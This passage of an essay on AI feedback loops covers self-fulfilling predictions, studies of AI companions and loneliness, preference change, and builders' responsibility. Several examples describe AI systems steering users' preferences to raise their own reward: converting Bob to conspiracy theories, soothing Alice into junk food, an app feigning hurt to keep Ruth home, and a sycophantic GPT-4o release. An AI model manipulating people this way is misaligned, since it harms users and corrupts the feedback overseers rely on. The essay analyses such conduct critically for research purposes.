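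A second common check is calibration. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 40 per cent chance of survival, 40 per cent survive. This check detects the change in the hospital example, where the model still predicts 40 per cent for group B but only 20 per cent survive. In the same simplified setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old records stays calibrated after deployment only if doctors' decisions stay the same, or change only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. A model that is calibrated both before and after deployment therefore has not changed patients' outcomes.

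A failed calibration check doesn't show whether the change was good or bad, since the heart-attack model would fail too. Builders can also make the failure disappear by retraining the model. A model retrained on the hospital's new records would predict 20 per cent for group B and be right for as long as nobody treats those patients. Such a model is called stable in research on performative prediction.

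### Errors that nobody notices

A false prediction usually surprises someone, who may then look for the cause. King and Mertens, in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, argue that self-fulfilling predictions are especially troublesome because they remove this surprise, resulting in what they call "errors without error signals".

In one thought experiment, three police captains receive daily forecasts of crime hotspots, which a software bug has made random. The first captain sends extra officers to the predicted hotspots, the officers record more crime there, and she concludes that the forecasts are good. The second uses the forecasts only to share out the hardest patrols fairly, without changing how many officers go to each area. Her crime figures don't match the forecasts, so she suspects a fault. The third sends officers away from the predicted hotspots to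 spare them stress, which lowers recorded crime there, and she notices a mismatch too. The forecasts were equally useless to all three, but the first captain has the least reason to complain because her own decisions made the crime figures fit them.

The first captain will probably trust the next forecasts more. King and Mertens call this a credibility feedback loop. If the data scientists also train the system on her figures, the content of the forecasts changes too. Comparing every forecast with what happened doesn't help her, because her own patrols have made that comparison unreliable.

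The problem is most severe when acting on a prediction makes it impossible to find out whether it was wrong, as when doctors withdraw life support from coma patients with a poor prognosis. The patients die as predicted, but their deaths provide almost no evidence about the accuracy of the test used to make the prognosis. Many other predictions are easier to check. If a recommender offers chess videos to someone who hates chess, its viewing data will soon show that she doesn't watch them.

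One remedy is to randomise the prediction. In an experiment they described in 1968, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers at an elementary school that certain pupils were about to make great intellectual progress. In fact, they had picked these pupils, about a fifth of the school, at random. Eight months later, the chosen pupils' IQ scores had risen more than those of the others. Because the selection was random, the pupils' own promise couldn't explain the difference. Randomly varying a bank's credit scores would test their effect in the same way, although borrowers might reasonably object.

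### Lonely before or lonely after

A chatbot often makes no explicit prediction that researchers could check or randomise, so they commonly compare people who use it with people who don't. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers said they couldn't determine whether loneliness leads young people to AI, AI companionship affects their social lives, or something else explains the link.

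Young people who use AI companions could be lonelier than those who don't whether the companions do harm, good or neither. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and that half of them use an AI companion, as do a quarter of the other 700. That makes 325 users, close to Gallup's third. Of these users, 46 per cent are lonely, compared with 22 per cent of non-users, even though the companions have made nobody lonely. If the companions had cured 30 of the lonely users, 37 per cent of users would still be lonely, which is more than the 22 per cent of non-users.

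People who seek companionship from chatbots do seem to differ beforehand. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that users with smaller social networks were more likely to give companionship as their reason for using a chatbot, though they didn't use chatbots more intensively overall. Researchers can adjust for such differences only if they have measured them. In Gallup's data, for example, young people who had no friendships of any of the kinds surveyed stood out for lacking a trusted adult outside the family. Researchers whose survey didn't ask about this couldn't adjust for it.

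Following the same people over time helps somewhat. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When the study measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness. When it used a broader measure of social connection, the clear result was instead that feeling less connected predicted turning to chatbots more. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other.

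Talking to a chatbot could plausibly make people lonelier, but the fact that the chatbot use came first is weaker evidence than it seems. Someone whose relationship is falling apart may start talking to a chatbot in March and report being lonely in June, and the break-up could explain both.

### Taking the chatbot away

If a trial randomly assigns who gets an assistant, the two groups will be alike on average at the start, including in ways nobody measured. The difference between them afterwards estimates the effect of being offered the assistant, for people like those in the trial and for as long as the trial lasts.

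The trial still needs a control group that doesn't use the assistant. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) points out that an earlier trial of ChatGPT had none. Its participants became slightly less lonely and also socialised less, but people who didn't use the chatbot might have changed in the same way over those weeks. Participants who talked to the chatbot for longer were lonelier, but if they chose how long to talk, that comparison has the same weakness as Gallup's.

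People who have never used AI are also getting harder to find. Light users haven't disappeared. In the United States, Britain and Canada, nearly half of the young people in Gallup's survey had used AI at most a few times in the past month. But light users may become less typical as they become rarer, and they live among people who use AI every day.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 Americans who already used ChatGPT to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks.

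Loneliness fell more in the 14-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. The 14-day group also saw more people face to face, and some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from a chatbot. The researchers found no significant change in mood, general well-being or time spent working.

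This is much better evidence of cause and effect than Gallup's correlation, but it has limits. The researchers screened 7,900 people and took only those willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded some of the people who depend on it most. Participants knew which group they were in, and some may have expected to feel more sociable without AI. The researchers had the comparison group give up AI for one day, partly to reduce this problem. They had also chosen a sample size to detect an effect three times as large as the one they found, so the result needs repeating.

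Dropout also differed between the groups. In the 14-day group, whose members could earn an $80 bonus, 86 per cent completed the final survey, compared with 74 per cent in the one-day group, whose bonus was $5.71. If people who were doing well socially were the most likely to leave the one-day group, AI would look worse than it is. A reanalysis that allowed for dropout gave similar results, but it could correct only for differences that the researchers recorded. Of the 14-day participants who finished, 19 per cent had used AI at least once when they weren't supposed to, which would tend to shrink the measured effect.

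Withdrawing AI also doesn't undo all the effects of introducing it. Suppose a woman has used an AI assistant for three years, and her colleagues have stopped expecting her to ask them for advice. Two weeks without it won't give her the working relationships she would have had if she had never started. The reduction in loneliness was larger among people who had had ChatGPT accounts longer, which would be consistent with an effect that builds up slowly. But nobody randomised account age, and early adopters may differ in other ways.

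### Users who affect one another

Trials that randomize individuals usually rely on the assumption that giving a system to one person doesn't change the outcome for another. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference. AI systems violate it easily because all users' behaviour feeds one shared system, whose output goes back to each of them, as *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes. One viewer's behaviour can therefore affect a stranger's recommendations.

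Interference can make a system look more beneficial than it is. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, and a random half get an assistant that improves their application letters. The half with the assistant win 70 jobs and the other half win 30, so their success rates are 14 per cent and 6 per cent. The assistant appears to raise an applicant's chances by eight percentage points. But if everyone gets it, there are still only 100 jobs, so the success rate is 10 per cent, the same as without it.

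Interference between the groups in an experiment can also hide harm. Suppose a video site tests a ranking that favours angry videos by showing it to half its viewers. The ranking makes those viewers 4 points angrier on some scale. Video makers also respond by producing angrier material, which reaches everybody. This response would add 6 points if all viewers had the new ranking, but in the test it adds 3 points to both groups. The test group becomes 7 points angrier and the control group 3, so the site reports an effect of 4 points. Releasing the ranking to everyone would raise anger by 10 points.

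Randomising whole communities reduces this problem. A company could release a feature in some towns and not in others, so that most people who influence one another are in the same group. For medical models, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a similar design, in which researchers randomly choose which care-givers get access to the model and then compare their patients' outcomes. In the earlier hospital example, this comparison would reveal the harm even if the model had a high AUC, because 50 per cent of patients whose doctors used the model would survive, compared with 60 per cent of the others.

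Randomising whole towns gives less precise results than randomising individuals, because people in the same town tend to resemble one another. Suppose a company randomises 20 towns with 500 users each, and differences between towns account for 5 per cent of the variation in loneliness. The standard correction divides the 10,000 users by 1 + 499 × 0.05, or about 26, so they provide as much information as about 385 people assigned individually. A simple one-off comparison would need about 3,100 individually assigned people to have a good chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found.

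Even separate towns affect each other if they share a model. When a company trains on data from all 20 towns, those without the new feature still get a system that has learned from those with it. To measure the whole feedback loop, the company would have to run a separate copy of the model for each group of towns and retrain it only on that group's data. Few outsiders could do this, and the company might have two worse products during the trial.

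### Slow effects and moving systems

Some effects appear only after a typical experiment has ended. Zhao and colleagues questioned participants again two weeks after the 14-day group had regained access to AI. That group reported feeling more competent and more in control of their lives than the one-day group. Neither difference had been significant at the end of the 14 days, so a study that stopped then would have missed both. These findings are less secure than the main one because only 442 of the 625 participants answered the later survey.

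Longer studies lose more participants. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and surveyed them again about a year later. Only 439 responded, and 108 of those had stopped using the service. People who were heavily engaged at the start tended to remain so, and those who were heavily engaged a year later spent less time with other people and had lower well-being.

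The paper's subtitle states that lasting AI companionship predicts lower well-being "through lower human interaction". But the researchers measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later well-being in the same follow-up survey. The same pattern would appear if someone became unhappy for another reason, then saw fewer friends and turned to the chatbot more. Early engagement had no significant direct link with later well-being once the analysis accounted for later engagement. The study is better evidence that heavy use persists than that it causes unhappiness. A year with a chatbot may also change what people expect of a friend, so the same survey answer could mean different things at the beginning and the end.

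The system also changes while researchers study it. OpenAI released and withdrew a sycophantic version of GPT-4o within about a week in April 2025, so a year-long study of ChatGPT users that began that January would have included a few days with a noticeably different assistant. Its results would average over several versions, some of them withdrawn before the study was published.

Researchers can use a staggered release to separate a system's effect from what would have happened anyway. A company introduces a feature region by region in random order, and researchers compare regions that have it with regions still waiting. Suppose the loneliness rate rises from 30 to 34 per cent in regions with the feature and from 30 to 33 per cent in those without it. The estimated effect is one percentage point, whereas a before-and-after comparison of the regions with the feature would give four.

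Comparing regions that have a feature with regions still waiting for it works only until the last region gets it, so a six-month rollout can't measure harm that takes two years to appear. If engineers revise the feature halfway through, the later regions get a different version from the one the earlier regions started with. A company can extend the comparison by keeping a small random group on the old version for longer, and can account for revisions by recording which version each person used.

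### What outsiders can test

People outside a company usually can't decide who gets a system, but they can examine what it does. Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia (2024), in *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces*, describe the usual methods. Auditors change the information given to a decision aid and see whether its output changes. Researchers studying polarisation create fake accounts (sock puppets) that imitate different viewing habits, then record what the site recommends to them. Safety testers check whether language models produce undesirable text.

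Auditors can use these methods to establish how a system treats a certain kind of user at a certain time, and can detect changes in the system by repeating them every month. A sock puppet that watches 200 chess videos can show whether the recommender stops offering anything else, but not whether a person would have kept watching or switched to cookery, or whether she would have come to like chess more. Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia mainly criticise such tests for leaving out the interface, which affects how people respond and what data they supply. They cite the view that TikTok's video layout makes poor recommendations less noticeable. A fake account would record a poor recommendation but not whether viewers noticed it.

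Browser extensions solve part of this problem by letting researchers randomise what real people encounter without the company's help. One experiment used an extension to swap search results, and another used one to block ChatGPT. Such experiments can measure how people respond to a system, but not how the company's next model responds to those people, because only the company controls the retraining.

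### Modelling both sides of the loop

When no experiment can cover the whole loop, researchers can write down how they think the loop works and calculate the consequences. Dean and colleagues call this a formal interaction model. In such a model, each user and the AI system have their own internal states. At each step, a user's new state depends on her old state and on what the system shows her, and her behaviour depends on her state. The system's state changes in response to what users do. These models follow individuals, whereas the basic theory of performative prediction describes a whole population's data.

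In their simplest example, a user's state is her attention span *x*, and a site shows her videos of quality *q*. She watches for a time *q* × *x*. Her attention span at the next step is 0.5*x* + *q*, so it fades by half each time and good videos restore it. If quality stays at 1, her attention span settles at 2, and so does her watch time. Now suppose the site cuts quality to 0.5:

| Step after the cut | Attention span | Watch time |
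|---|---|---|
| First video | 2 | 1 |
| Second video | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Third video | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| In the long run | 1 | 0.5 |

A test that ended after the first video would show that the cut had halved her watch time, but her watch time eventually falls by three quarters. If the equations are right, researchers can therefore use the model to estimate a long-term effect from a short experiment. They can also use it to compare designs that nobody has deployed, or to decide which quantities a site should monitor.

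The equations may well be wrong. Many simulators of recommender systems treat the supply of videos as fixed, so they leave out how creators respond, as the video makers did in the anger example. Dean and colleagues found that research on recommenders had focused much more on predicting and controlling effects on society than on checking the models against real interactions. Such checks are informative even when a model fails them. One study they cite tested the common assumption that how often a user sees a type of content doesn't affect how much she enjoys it, and found that it does.

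Some parts of a model may also be impossible to estimate from ordinary records. In the attention example, a watch time of 1 could come from a video quality of 1 and an attention span of 1, or from a quality of 0.5 and an attention span of 2. A site that logs only watch time can't tell a good video shown to a tired viewer from a poor one shown to a fresh viewer. To separate them, it would have to run an experiment that measures quality independently and varies it at random.

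## By whose preferences should a change in a person be judged?

Even after a perfect experiment, researchers would have to decide what counts as leaving someone worse off. Economists and AI builders usually judge this by what people want. But a system may have changed what people want, which would also change the standard used to judge the system.

Suppose Ruth has never used a companion app. She rates an evening with friends at 7 out of 10 and expects that an evening with the app would be a 3. Six months later she spends most evenings with the app, and her ratings are 4 for friends and 8 for the app. Each evening she has switched is a loss of 4 points by her earlier ratings (from 7 to 3) and a gain of 4 by her later ones (from 4 to 8). One could also compare how she rated her evenings at the time, which gives 7 before and 8 now, a gain of 1. That comparison assumes that an 8 still means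 what it meant six months ago.

The arithmetic is right each time. What Ruth wants or values has changed, which is called a preference change, and we couldn't decide which of her ratings to use just by measuring them more precisely.

### What she wanted before

If we judge the change by Ruth's earlier ratings, which the app had no influence on, its builder can't get a better result by changing her mind. But by the same rule, a good deal of education is harmful. If a boy would rather play football than practise the piano, every lesson makes him worse off by his ratings at eight, even if at twenty he would refuse to give up music.

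Earlier preferences can also rest on ignorance that research couldn't fix. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches someone something she could learn only by having it and also changes what she cares about. In Paul (2019), *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, Dracula offers to make you a vampire. Your vampire friends all recommend it, but you can't know what it would be like, and the bite may have changed their desires. Paul's real-life example is having a child. Ruth's 3 was also a guess about something she hadn't tried, although an app is easier to imagine than parenthood.

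Builders who fix a system's goal at the start face the same difficulty. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Charlie, who approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought when the builders of a therapy chatbot record his preferences. A chatbot trained to satisfy those preferences would encourage the patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them, an effect the paper calls lock-in.

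Acting on a person's original preferences can also lead him to reject them. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and his assistant could motivate him to become one, but he will hate it once he does. An assistant that kept following his original ambition would keep him writing poems even though it made him miserable.

### Being glad afterwards

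The best-known case for using later judgements comes from research on nudges, changes to how a choice is presented, such as listing healthy dishes first on a menu. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein wrote in 2008 that nudges should "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, takes this to mean that the person nudged would be glad of it afterwards, if she had all the evidence, had plenty of time and made no mistakes in reasoning.

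Paul and Sunstein themselves pointed out a problem with this test in 2019. Suppose a government nudges a man who prefers a child-free life into adopting. He comes to love the child and is glad he was nudged. The nudge passes the test, but only because it changed his values. Pettigrew adds the case of Deborah, adapted from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman. Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. The risk would be gone if she waited three months. If she conceives now, she will love the child and wouldn't exchange it for any other, but that is a bad reason not to wait.

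An AI system can produce such gladness without anyone planning it. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. If its builders trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging. Alice ends up eating badly and truly satisfied, which would have horrified her earlier self.

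Requiring approval both before and after a change would rule out Ruth's app, because her earlier self objects, but Pettigrew has a counterexample to this test too. A woman values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If she adopts, those values will fall to 12 and 8. She would approve of adopting both before and after, yet she would end up with a life she hardly values, when she could have had one she valued at 120, with slight regret.

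Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group of selves at different times. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a book he wrote after a long period of deciding whether to adopt a child himself, he argues that whoever decides now is deciding for all of them. She should therefore take a weighted average of how each self values a life. Here the present self gets three quarters of the weight, as in his examples:

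| Case | New life, rated before | New life, rated after | Weighted average | Old life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy parent | 8 | 128 | 38 | 12 |
| Unhappy parent | 128 | 12 | 99 | 120 |
| Ruth and the app | 3 | 8 | 4.25 | 7 |

The old life needs no averaging, because in these examples a person who keeps it also keeps her values. A nudge must do better than the old life both on the weights she uses beforehand and on those she uses afterwards. Pettigrew accepts the first nudge and rejects the second. A nudge towards the app also fails, and it would fail on the weights Ruth uses beforehand unless she gave her present self less than a fifth of the total.

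The method handles these cases well, but it gives strong feelings a lot of influence. The happy parent's nudge passes because he comes to value parenthood at 128. If he had come to value it at 20, the average would have been 11 and the nudge would have failed. A builder could therefore justify changing people against their present wishes by making them attached enough to the result.

The weights are also largely up to the person choosing. *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (Burri, 2022) discusses Pettigrew's example of Fernando, who can commit a tenth of his pension to charity now but knows that in retirement he would rather commission portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks it reasonable to give more weight to selves who resemble the present one, so Fernando should commit the money. But if Fernanda wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity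 later, the same reasoning favours the portraits. Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give more weight to her later self because its values are morally better. Pettigrew's theory allows this, but the choice of weights then depends on a moral judgement.

### Life without the app

Another option is to use the preferences Ruth would have now if she had never installed the app. This accounts for how her preferences would have changed over six months anyway. Suppose her ratings without the app would have drifted to 6 for friends and 4 for the app. By those ratings, each evening she switched from friends to the app is a loss of 2.

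If researchers could find a control group, a trial could estimate how people like Ruth change on average without the app, but not how Ruth herself would have changed. "Without the app" is also ambiguous, because she might have used a rival's app, watched television or joined a choir, and each could have left her with different tastes.

A life without AI isn't neutral either. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed adaptive preferences, which shrink to fit what a person can get, as when the fox in the fable decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster distinguished this unchosen adaptation from deliberately training oneself to want less. A woman who has lived for years with a husband who disapproves of her going out may rate an evening with friends at 2. If an assistant encourages her to see people and her rating rises to 7, the preferences she would have had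 without it are a poor standard for judging the change.

Adaptation could equally explain Ruth's later ratings. After she has turned down a dozen invitations, her friends may stop asking, and she may decide that their evenings were never much fun. One could test this by getting the friends to invite her again. If her rating soon rises back towards 7, the 4 probably reflected the lack of invitations more than a lasting change in what she values. If it stays at 4 after several good evenings, her values may have changed.

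### Reflection and lists of goods

Some preference change is just learning, in which case the better-informed preference seems the right one to use. If Ruth's rating of the app falls from 8 to 5 once she understands that it doesn't miss her while she is out, 3 of the original 8 points depended on a mistake. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) accepts informed preferences as a partial solution, but points out that they don't help when someone's values have really changed, since the new values are no better informed than the old ones. If Ruth knows exactly what the app is and still rates it 8, more facts won't settle whether to use her earlier preferences or her current ones.

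Removing errors of reasoning is harder than removing errors of fact, because people disagree about which reasoning is mistaken. Pettigrew gives the example of a worker who pays £140 a month into a pension. The government could nudge him into paying £200. Whether he would be glad of the nudge on reflection depends on how much he cares about himself in old age, and theorists dispute how little he can care and still be rational. Pettigrew thinks the nudger should nearly always use the person's own view of what is rational.

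Reflection may also lead to more than one answer. Paul and Sunstein (2025) concede in *As Judged by Themselves* that in transformative cases people might be happy with their choice either way, so their own judgement doesn't single out one option. Elsewhere Sunstein suggests looking in such cases at what informed, active choosers typically select, or examining welfare directly. But the people best informed about life after a transformation are those who have undergone it, and it may have changed the preferences they judge by.

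Asking about welfare fits Sunstein's view of the test's purpose. Sunstein (2024) calls welfare the "lodestar" and people's own judgements a good but imperfect way to check it. On objective accounts of welfare, some things, typically friendship, health and knowledge, are good for a person whether or not she wants them. On these accounts, Ruth has lost something by seeing less of her friends, however she rates the evenings, and the app can't improve the result by making her stop caring about them.

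But someone has to write the list and decide how much each item counts. A contented hermit would do badly on a list that weights friendship heavily, and Ruth's old friends may have been unkind to her. A company that overrode her wishes on the grounds that it knew what was good for her would also have an excuse for steering her however it liked. Objective measures are more useful as a warning. If Ruth reports a better life while she sleeps less, spends more and has nobody to call when she is ill, there is good reason to doubt that the 8 fully describes how well her life is going.

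### When a system can influence its own reward

Carroll and colleagues express the problem in the mathematics that builders use to train AI agents. In the standard version, an agent takes an action *a*, the world moves from state *s* to state *s′*, and a fixed reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) scores the result. They add a variable *θ* for the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The score becomes *R_θ*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), so the same event can score differently depending on *θ*. The agent's actions can change *θ* as well as the world.

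A builder then has to choose which *θ* to use for scoring, and existing training methods make that choice implicitly. Applied to Ruth, with the 6 and 4 assumed earlier for life without the app, four of the possible choices give these results:

| Ratings used | Training method that resembles it | Each switched evening | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those at the start | Learning a person's preferences once, then training on them | −4 | Locks in early wishes |
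| Those at each moment | Recommenders trained on engagement over time | −4 at first, then +1 | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Those at the end | Usual training of chatbots on human ratings | +4 | Rewards any influence that wins approval |
| Those she would have had without the system | Some proposals for safer recommenders | −2 | Gives up on improving her preferences further |

The matches with real training methods are approximate, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, but the second row shows why a system might displease someone for a while. Suppose Ruth's ratings change suddenly after 30 evenings with the app. Those 30 evenings score 120 points less in total than evenings with friends would have, and each later one scores 1 point more than the 7 she would have had. An agent trained to maximise her total over two months would leave her with her friends. An agent trained to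 maximise it over a year would change her, because the 335 later evenings would add 335 points, more than the 120 lost.

Shortening the period doesn't remove the problem. Clickbait gets an immediate reaction but reduces users' trust later, so an agent that plans only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer periods partly to avoid clickbait.

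Good and bad influence can also look the same in the equations. In the paper's main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system shows him some, he will become a conspiracy theorist and want more. The first exposure scores −100 and each later one +100, so an agent that maximizes the sum of Bob's moment-by-moment ratings will convert him if it has at least three steps. If the system instead showed him mathematics, which he hated until he had learned some, the numbers could be identical, but most people would approve of the influence.

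Carroll and colleagues also tried to avoid picking a *θ*. Under their strictest rule, a system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Suppose Ruth would otherwise spend Friday alone, which both her earlier and later selves rate at 2. The app may suggest seeing friends, which her earlier self rates at 7 and her later self at 4. It may not replace the evenings she already spends with friends, because her earlier self would object. The rule protects people well, but in many settings it permits only doing nothing. A therapy chatbot might have to stay silent if its patient could reach any state of mind, however unhealthy, in which they would object to what it was about to say.

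All eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared either rewarded some undesirable influence or were too cautious to be much use, even on the assumption that the builder knows every possible *θ* and how each action would change it. Real builders know far less, but more data alone wouldn't solve the problem. Still, people help friends and children through changes in their values without having a theory of how to do it, and Carroll and colleagues take this as a reason to hope for acceptable compromises.

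### Judging how the change came about

Two versions of Ruth's app could both leave her with ratings of 4 and 8. The first tells her at the start that heavy users often see less of their friends, and asks every month whether she is happy with how she spends her evenings. The second has learned that she stays longer if it sounds hurt when she mentions going out. Every standard based on her ratings treats the two alike, as long as she would have had the same ratings without either. Most people would think the second version worse, though the two differ only in how they changed her.

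Zhi-Xuan and colleagues move in this direction by holding an assistant to the standards of its role. A good assistant doesn't pretend to know which option is best when a choice is hard. It lets a person's values grow through exploration and reflection, and doesn't manipulate or restrict them. They argue that the people affected should negotiate these standards. Role-based standards fit the two apps well, since a good companion wouldn't sulk when Ruth went out. But they also say change must happen in "normatively acceptable" ways, and admit that it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate from illegitimate change.

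Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limits on how a system may influence the formation of preferences. They divide preferences into layers, from passing wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values. A system should still try to make the person's life go well, but only in ways that meet five conditions:

- It doesn't set the layers against each other, as it might if Ruth enjoys the app each evening but values being a loyal friend.
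- She endorses the course of events when she looks back.
- Her preferences stay within set limits of where they would have been under some baseline.
- Her factual beliefs don't become less accurate.
- When the system is unsure what she wants, it keeps her options open.

The third condition is the most concrete. Kanwal and Tran cap the gap between a person's preferences with the system and under the baseline, both at any moment and in total over time. If Ruth's ratings would otherwise have stayed at 7 and 3, the simplest measure adds the changes in the two ratings and gives a gap of 3 + 5 = 8. But a lasting change counts toward the total again in every period, so even a modest new liking for vegetables would reach the cap after enough periods. The baseline can also be chosen in different ways. For a teaching system, it might be a human tutor. Kanwal and Tran concede that no intervention is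 an inadequate baseline when someone's existing path involves addiction or violence.

Kanwal and Tran's second condition judges endorsement by the person's preferences at the end. This brings back the problem with asking whether someone is glad afterwards, since a successful indoctrinator would pass. The other conditions are meant to catch such cases, but the paper is a sketch, with no experiments and no values for its limits.

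A simpler test of the process is whether the change was open, reversible and endorsed. Openness counts against the app that sounds hurt, because that works better if Ruth doesn't recognize it as a tactic. But openness alone is weak protection. People who saw "Sponsored" labels or warnings about flattery were influenced almost as much as those who didn't. And if Paul is right, even a full description isn't enough for someone to know what a transformative experience will be like.

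People can easily overstate how reversible a change is. Ruth can delete the app in seconds, but that won't make her friends start inviting her again. More generally, as Paul points out, a choice can seem reversible when its effect on the person is not. But learning to read is also hard to undo, and few people object to it. Irreversibility is better treated as a reason to demand stronger evidence of benefit beforehand than as a fault in itself.

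Endorsement is better evidence if it covers the method as well as the result. Pettigrew thinks we should ask whether people are glad they were nudged, not only whether they are glad of what they chose. Ruth might like her evenings with the app and still be angry to learn that it had sounded hurt to keep her at home. Her anger would be good evidence against the app, because it would come from preferences the app had helped to form. Her not minding would be weaker evidence in its favour, since the app might have changed her view of such tactics too.

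Pettigrew also thinks it matters who causes the change. In his example, someone hasn't decided how much weight to give her future selves. The government nudges her into a life, and she later endorses both that life and the way she came to it. Pettigrew objects to the nudge, even though nothing has gone wrong on a common view of autonomy. He thinks a government, or perhaps any actor with great power over someone's life, shouldn't shape her goals, just as it shouldn't put party propaganda in schools. He makes an exception if there is strong evidence that she would have chosen those goals herself.

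We can use the process test to condemn the app that sounds hurt without deciding which of Ruth's ratings is right. But the test doesn't measure how much harm an app does, and the more honest app could pass it and still leave her with fewer friends. A researcher who reports a single figure for that app's effect on her welfare has therefore chosen between her ratings.

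## Why might builders bear a special responsibility?

People who agree that a system changed someone for the worse could still disagree about who should answer for it. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2024) give an invented example in *Making a Murderer*. Police arrest Tyler, an 18-year-old with no criminal record, for possessing methamphetamine that he meant to sell. A risk assessment tool, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, rates him high risk, so the judge rules out probation and gives him the maximum sentence of five years. In prison, a cellmate blackmails Tyler, who joins a gang for protection. Within six months of his release, he kills a man in a robbery that goes wrong. The tool's prediction came true because the judge acted on it.

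### Cause, blame and duty

The killing had several causes, including the score, the sentence, the blackmail and Tyler's own decisions. If any of these had been absent, it wouldn't have happened. Moral responsibility is narrower than causal responsibility, because we usually hold people morally responsible only for what they could have foreseen and avoided. That excludes the software but perhaps not its builders. Legal responsibility depends on local law. A court would convict Tyler of the killing, and the company that made the tool would probably never appear in the case.

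A lawful practice can still be open to moral criticism. In Wisconsin, prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from a tool called COMPAS, with a warning not to use them to decide on probation or the severity of the sentence. The trial court cited the scores anyway when it ruled out probation. Wisconsin's supreme court later held that judges may consider such scores as one factor among many. The ruling did not settle whether the makers of COMPAS ought to have found out how its scores affect the people they describe.

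A special responsibility is one that someone has because of their position, such as a lifeguard's responsibility for swimmers. A builder's duty not to lie isn't special, because everyone has it. A builder may deserve no blame for a past effect that nobody suspected, and still have a duty to look for it in the next version. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, compare this to unconscious bias. People may not be fully accountable for biases they don't know they have, but they can try to become aware of them.

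### Power and public speech

One argument for a special responsibility is based on power. People whose decisions can change many lives should take more care over those decisions than other people need to. Builders of widely used systems make such decisions, so they should take more care.

This doesn't apply to every builder. Van Basshuysen, in *Performative Power in Science*, writes that a scientific claim's power to change what it describes depends on how many people it reaches, how far they accept it and how relevant it is to them. If an unknown blogger predicts that a bank will collapse tomorrow, nothing much happens, but the same prediction from a respected think tank could start a run. A forecast that a cryptocurrency will soar has no effect if it reaches only people who would never buy any. By the same reasoning, a student whose recommender has forty users has much less to answer for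 than a company with a billion. (Hardt and colleagues' formal measure of performative power could put numbers on the difference.)

But all public speech influences people. A popular novelist may change how millions of readers think about marriage, and nobody expects her to measure the effect. If influence alone created a special responsibility, novelists, preachers and columnists would have it too.

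Van Basshuysen answers that the problem is claims having more influence than their quality warrants. In 2010 the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that countries with public debt above 90 per cent of GDP consistently had negative growth. Governments around the world used the finding to justify spending cuts. Other economists published similar results, which probably gave it more weight. In 2013 Thomas Herndon, then a graduate student, and his colleagues found a spreadsheet error and several flaws in the method. Van Basshuysen uses "monopoly" for a single weak but influential claim, and "tyranny of the majority" for many similar weak claims that are influential together.

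AI systems can have both kinds of concentrated power. One flawed assistant may advise millions of people, and several competing assistants may share a flaw because their builders trained them in similar ways. Outsiders also have less chance of correcting these flaws, because few people outside a company can examine its logs the way Herndon could examine a spreadsheet to find the error.

The argument from power therefore still applies to builders whose systems have great influence that outsiders can't easily check, but it doesn't require those builders to have no influence. A forecast that allows for people's reactions may be more accurate than one that ignores them, and still change what people do. If every existing forecast plays down a danger, a better one will change behaviour more, and that would be an improvement. Risk scores can also do good by coming true. A low score might keep a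 defendant out of prison, and he might stay out of trouble because he kept his job.

Van Basshuysen would hold scientists responsible for the quality of their claims and for harmful effects they could anticipate, but would spread responsibility for the claims' power more widely, among universities, journals, the press and political institutions. Epidemiologists, for instance, couldn't have foreseen the sudden demand for their forecasts in early 2020. This excuse is weaker for a company that seeks a large audience by advertising its assistant and building it into phones, and that counts the audience's growth as a success.

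### Foresight, profit and control

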